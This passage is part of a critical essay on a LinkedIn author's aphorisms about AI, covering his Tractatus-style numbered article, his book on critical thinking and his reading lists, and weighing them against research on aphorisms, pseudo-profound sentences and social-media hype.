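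The article, which is the fourth chapter of a book, consists of 21 numbered propositions. Proposition 4 introduces the imagined future, propositions 4.1 to 4.10 describe it, and each of those ten has one comment, numbered 4.1.1, 4.2.1 and so on. Durmus calls the approach "somewhat experimental" and says Wittgenstein's clarity and depth inspired it.

### What the numbers do

The model is Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). In a footnote to the first proposition, Wittgenstein explains that each proposition's number shows its logical weight, and that 1.1 is a comment on 1, 1.11 a comment on 1.1, and so on. A comment need not follow logically from the proposition above it, but it often settles what that proposition means. For example, proposition 1 is that the world is all that is the case. A reader could easily misunderstand this without 1.1, which adds that the world consists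 of facts, not of things.

Durmus's numbering is mostly a matter of layout. It does show which proposition each comment belongs to, and "This balance" in 4.1.1 makes no sense without 4.1. But the ten main propositions do not build on one another, so he could swap the ones about conversation and slowness without losing anything. Each also gets exactly one comment, however much explanation it needs.

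Proposition 4.3 is that education will come to value wisdom more than accumulating information. The comment reads, "Wisdom, unlike information, cannot be downloaded; it must be lived and experienced." That is plausible if wisdom means judgment gained through practice, but it doesn't support the prediction. Schools could agree that wisdom takes experience and still test recall, which is easier to grade. Durmus also doesn't explain how to teach something students have to live through. *Critical thinking has become an AI‑era buzzword* (Kells, 2026) is more practical. Kells, who teaches humanities at IE University in Spain, thinks judgment grows through repeated practice, feedback and revision, and suggests tasks such as a science experiment that disproves the student's own hypothesis.

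In proposition 4.8, AI becomes "a partner on the human journey, not a leader". The comment adds that it serves to enhance human capabilities, not to replace them. These are different relationships, because a partner, unlike a servant, has a say in where the journey goes. If hospital software disagrees with a doctor, the first view suggests that the doctor should reconsider, while the second lets the doctor ignore the software. Whether AI enhances or replaces people also depends on whom one asks, since AI that lets one translator do the work of three enhances that translator's abilities and replaces the other two. Durmus assumes that someone has solved the control problem, but he doesn't say who would keep AI in its place as a partner, so the problem remains.

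The last pair borrows most openly from Wittgenstein, whose book ends with the instruction to be silent about what one cannot speak about. Durmus writes in 4.10, "What cannot be spoken about is the journey of the human soul," but in 4.10.1 he describes that journey as "a path of self-discovery, growth, and fulfillment."

The article is also hard to judge as a forecast. It begins with "If we imagine a future" and continues in the present tense, so its propositions sound like predictions, even though Durmus presents them only as imagined.

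None of the three visible comments questions a proposition or asks what one means. One reader only thanks Durmus. Another enjoys "this impressionistic take on AI" and asks who makes his illustrations. The street artist is glad that somebody is imagining a better future and contrasts the article with "the usual unquestioning AI fanboy stuff". "Impressionistic" is a good description, since the article is coherent enough as a set of impressions and only its numbers give readers a reason to test it more strictly.

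### Critical thinking in a feed

Several of the article's themes also appear in *Critical Thinking is Your Superpower* (2024), though it is unclear which came first. The article praises curiosity "not mediated by instant answers" and welcomes uncertainty. In the book's description, Durmus complains of "an age of instant answers" in which people prize certainty over curiosity, and he recommends asking better questions and doubting "with purpose".

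The 139-page book promises more practical help than the article, including a framework, exercises and tests. These are sensible additions because someone who agrees that slow thinking is valuable still has to learn how to do it.

The description also promises to help readers resist "oversimplified narratives", but it opens with the saying that critical thinking "is not a luxury but a duty", which is itself a large simplification. Seven of the article's 21 propositions similarly contrast what something is with what it is not, or is not only. The pattern is memorable, but it often rejects a view that few people hold, such as the view that critical thinking is a luxury.

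Kells fears that critical thinking could become a "hollow buzzword", and argues that feeds full of short texts and videos leave users no time for the reflection it requires, so they go straight from consuming to judging. Kells does not mention Durmus, but Durmus recommends slow thought in a setting that, on this account, prevents it. Durmus could answer that the people who need his advice are on the feed. A sentence that made one of them stop scrolling would do some good, though nobody has measured whether his sentences do this.

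### Missing evidence and conditions

Web searches found no published criticism that names Durmus and no experiment that used his posts. The available objections are to aphorisms or social media writing about AI in general, and they apply to some of his work more than the rest.

In *How to avoid that your post about AI helps the hype*, the blogger Hidde de Vries (2025) argues that people accidentally feed hype when they make claims without evidence or conditions, such as calling AI inevitable, predicting untested time savings or warning that those who do not use it will stay behind. Whether AI helps depends on the task, and short claims leave out such conditions. Durmus's 2020 forecast about companies without machine learning is a clear example of the "stay behind" warning.

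De Vries's own evidence shows how much conditions matter. He cites a METR experiment in which software developers thought AI was saving them 24% of their time but took 19% longer with it. The developers used AI tools from early 2025, and repeating the result without that date would mislead readers about today's tools as badly as the claims De Vries criticizes.

In defense of aphorisms, readers don't expect them to cite sources, and a short text can raise a question for a longer one to answer. Durmus sometimes writes the longer text, as he did on ethics officers, but people usually share the quote card without it, and a reader who sees only the card cannot tell whether a supporting argument exists.

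Readers may not mind when AI rewrites a LinkedIn post. For *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) asked 214 LinkedIn users to rate one real post from before 2020 and three AI-rewritten posts on five-point scales, without telling them about the AI. On average, the rewriting made almost no difference to how trustworthy the posts seemed (0.016 points). But one of the four prompts told the model to add an idea that was not in the original. Those posts scored 0.23 points higher for trustworthiness than posts the model had only refined, even though no human author had checked the new idea.

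The advantage over the human originals was less consistent and was statistically significant for only one of the two models. The experiment also used only six original posts, mostly about marketing and news, and hid the authors' names. Durmus signs his cards, and people who follow him may already trust him. Still, 96% of participants said they had relied on the content when judging the posts, and they evidently did not mark posts down for unsupported additions.

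Fewer studies examine LinkedIn posts about AI itself. In *Exploring the Views of Hospitality Professionals on LinkedIn*, Barreda, de la Cruz and colleagues (2026) used text mining to study these professionals' opinions about generative AI. They did not examine whether posts about the technology make readers better informed.

### Vagueness and the sound of truth

Another objection is that aphorisms are too vague to be wrong. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, describe their "notorious vagueness" and give the example "Woes unite foes". It is unclear whether the foes must become friends or only stop fighting, and therefore what would refute the saying. "A partner, not a leader" has the same problem.

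When readers cannot check a statement, they may judge it by how it sounds. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh gave 60 American undergraduates 30 unfamiliar aphorisms that originally rhymed. Each student saw ten in their original form and twenty with a synonym that spoiled the rhyme, such as "Woes unite enemies". The students rated how accurately each aphorism described human behavior on a scale from 1 to 9. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38, and the two kinds of altered version averaged 5.15 and 5.33, although students found them all equally easy to understand. When asked afterwards whether rhyming aphorisms are more accurate, all 60 said no.

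In a second paper, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), the same psychologists found that the effect weakened when they warned people to separate an aphorism's poetic qualities from its meaning.

Durmus's English sayings rarely rhyme, so neither result applies to them directly. Two other effects that McGlone and Tofighbakhsh mention may matter more. Earlier experiments found that people are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, and more likely to endorse one from a prestigious source. Durmus, who runs an AI company, repeats his favorite lines for years and puts his name on his cards.

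The rhyme experiments do suggest a simple way to check an aphorism, by restating it in plainer words. Durmus writes, "Slowness is not inefficiency but a path to depth and authenticity in thinking." Put plainly, people often think better when they take their time. That is still worth saying, but it raises the question of when slowness helps. Taking time helps a judge deciding a criminal's sentence more than a driver who sees a child run into the road.

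A harsher version of the objection is that some impressive sentences mean nothing. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) tested this with sentences such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events", which computer programs had assembled at random from fashionable words. In the first of four studies, 279 Canadian undergraduates rated ten of these sentences for profundity on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and 27% of the students gave an average rating above 3.

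People could tell the difference to some extent. In the fourth study, 232 American adults rated the profundity of ten of these sentences at 2.29 on average and that of ten real motivational quotations at 3.13. People who did better on reasoning problems tended to find the nonsense less profound, though this is a correlation. The studies measured whether sentences seemed deep, not whether anyone believed or acted on them. Pennycook and colleagues also suggest that the brevity of Twitter posts helps nonsense spread, but they did not compare short texts with long ones.

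Most of Durmus's sayings belong with the motivational quotations because they use ordinary words and have a meaning. "AI is an accelerator of evolution" is closer to the random sentences, because readers would have to decide for themselves what is evolving and how they could tell that it had sped up.

One good reply is that some of Durmus's sayings are specific enough to be wrong, such as the one about diverse teams. Another is that vagueness can be useful. Pennycook and colleagues quote the literary critic William Empson on passages that convey so little that readers have to "invent statements" of their own. The commenters may have enjoyed doing this with *Beyond the Algorithm*. Vagueness works less well in advice, since two managers could draw opposite policies from the same line about partnership and each believe that Durmus agreed.

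### Attention and self-promotion

World of Weird Things' *why social media can’t stop hyping a.i* objects that social media rewards attention over accuracy. The programmer who writes the blog argues that platforms favor the right buzzwords, and that employees praise AI in public partly to look too modern to lay off. *Matt Shumer's Viral AI Post*, a newsletter commentary, criticizes an essay that compared AI to the early days of Covid and drew 50 million views in 72 hours. The newsletter's writer was alarmed that influential people, including an executive with more than 70,000 LinkedIn followers, repeated the essay without question.

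Critics of hype make mistakes too. Both pieces were skeptical of AI agents that work through long tasks on their own, which agents now do routinely in software. The viral essay was more accurate on this point than the commentary. Wide attention is therefore poor evidence for or against a claim.

In *What Users Post and Engage With on LinkedIn*, Usera, Cox and Walker (2026) sorted the posts of 1,001 users by theme. Posts about relationships with other people and posts marking observances drew more comments and reactions, while users more often reposted those about business or the writer's expertise. Durmus's cards and tool lists probably fall in the second group, so they would get more reposts but fewer comments.

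One defense of all this noise is that people learn from it. The University of St Andrews' *Don't believe the GenAI hype* (2026) describes Anna Brattstrom and Hassan Hamadi's study of 200,000 posts on X from the five months after ChatGPT's release. The reactions ran from dismissal to evangelism, and the university presents them as a mass learning event. That is plausible for a crowd of people trying a new tool and arguing about the results, but it is a weaker defense of one author's sayings when the visible replies contain no argument.

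LinkedIn has added a button for flagging posts that seem machine-made, though it is not meant for unsupported claims by people. Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reports that it passed a million clicks in its first two weeks. The button could still affect writers like Durmus, because polished "not this but that" contrasts now remind many readers of chatbots. In the experiment by Joos and colleagues, participants correctly judged whether AI had altered a post only 49% of the time. Durmus was writing such lines two years before ChatGPT appeared, and there is no sign that a model wrote them.

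The last objection concerns money. World of Weird Things complains about influencers who keep the hype going to sell courses, and *Matt Shumer's Viral AI Post* advises deep skepticism when founders or investors make giant claims about AI. Durmus does advertise his own work. *Beyond the Algorithm* ends with a note that the e-book is on Amazon, and one of his reading lists ends with a plug for his video.

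But he does so openly, and such a cheap e-book is unlikely to have made him rich. The newsletter that warns against interested parties also promotes its own AI education app. Self-promotion is normal on LinkedIn, even for academics. The University of Minnesota's *Five easy steps to build thought leadership on LinkedIn* (2026) advises that every post should strengthen both the writer's credibility and the university's message.

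A commercial motive is a reason to check some claims more carefully than others, though it does not make a claim false. Durmus's forecast about machine learning suits his business. His warning about the control problem is a poor sales pitch for an AI consultancy, although it may help someone who gives talks on AI ethics.

### "Thought drops" and reading lists

Durmus defends quotations in the preface to *Mindful AI*. He remembers devouring the *Meditations* of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius as a boy, and says they still inspire him more than 20 years later. He writes that quotations are "like thought drops" that sometimes give "insights that a hundred books can't." He adds that *Mindful AI* will have "fully served its purpose" if it inspires readers or makes them see AI from different angles.

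By that standard, much of the criticism is misplaced, because a saying can make someone look at AI differently without being precise or even true. But Durmus doesn't always keep to this modest aim. When he calls for regulation or makes forecasts about market position, he is asking readers to agree with him, and he needs to give them reasons.

Marcus Aurelius is also an awkward precedent, because he wrote the *Meditations* as notes to himself, and the short entries reminded him of Stoic arguments he already knew. A stranger who reads one of Durmus's lines on LinkedIn has no such arguments to recall.

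The case for brevity is stronger when it is based on reaching more readers. The University of Minnesota recommends short, skimmable posts with images, though it gives no data. Big Think's *Rhyme as reason* adds that people remember rhymes more easily, and that Nietzsche wrote in aphorisms because readers understand a well-phrased line faster than ordinary prose. Many people who would never open a technical report will read one sentence about it, but what they gain depends on whether that sentence prompts them to think or read further.

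His reading lists are therefore his best answer to the critics. In *A Selection of Valuable Resources around AI*, Durmus recommends twelve resources that he says helped him. The first is David Leslie's guide to AI ethics and safety in the public sector, written for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Durmus calls it "simply a Must-Read" for anyone seriously interested in the subject.

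Several other items on the list supply what his sayings leave out. They include guidance from the Alan Turing Institute and the UK's data protection regulator on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect. Durmus calls for ethical guidelines in general terms, while the list includes a set from the European research project SHERPA meant for use in design and development. It also includes a paper on auditing AI systems by German technical and security bodies, and a guide to ethical data science with a checklist.

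Durmus copied most of the list's descriptions from the resources themselves, and his own remarks are often as brief as "Nice Guide" or "Informative Paper". He doesn't say where the guides disagree or which ones a busy reader could skip. Some entries are out of date, including one on the draft of the EU's AI regulation, which has since become law. He also doesn't connect his sayings to specific sources, so someone who sees only a quote card would not know that the list exists. A card on explainability could name the guidance on explaining decisions, which would make it much more useful and only slightly longer.

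Even so, one reader thanked Durmus and added the list to an online collection of AI resources, the most practical response visible under either article.
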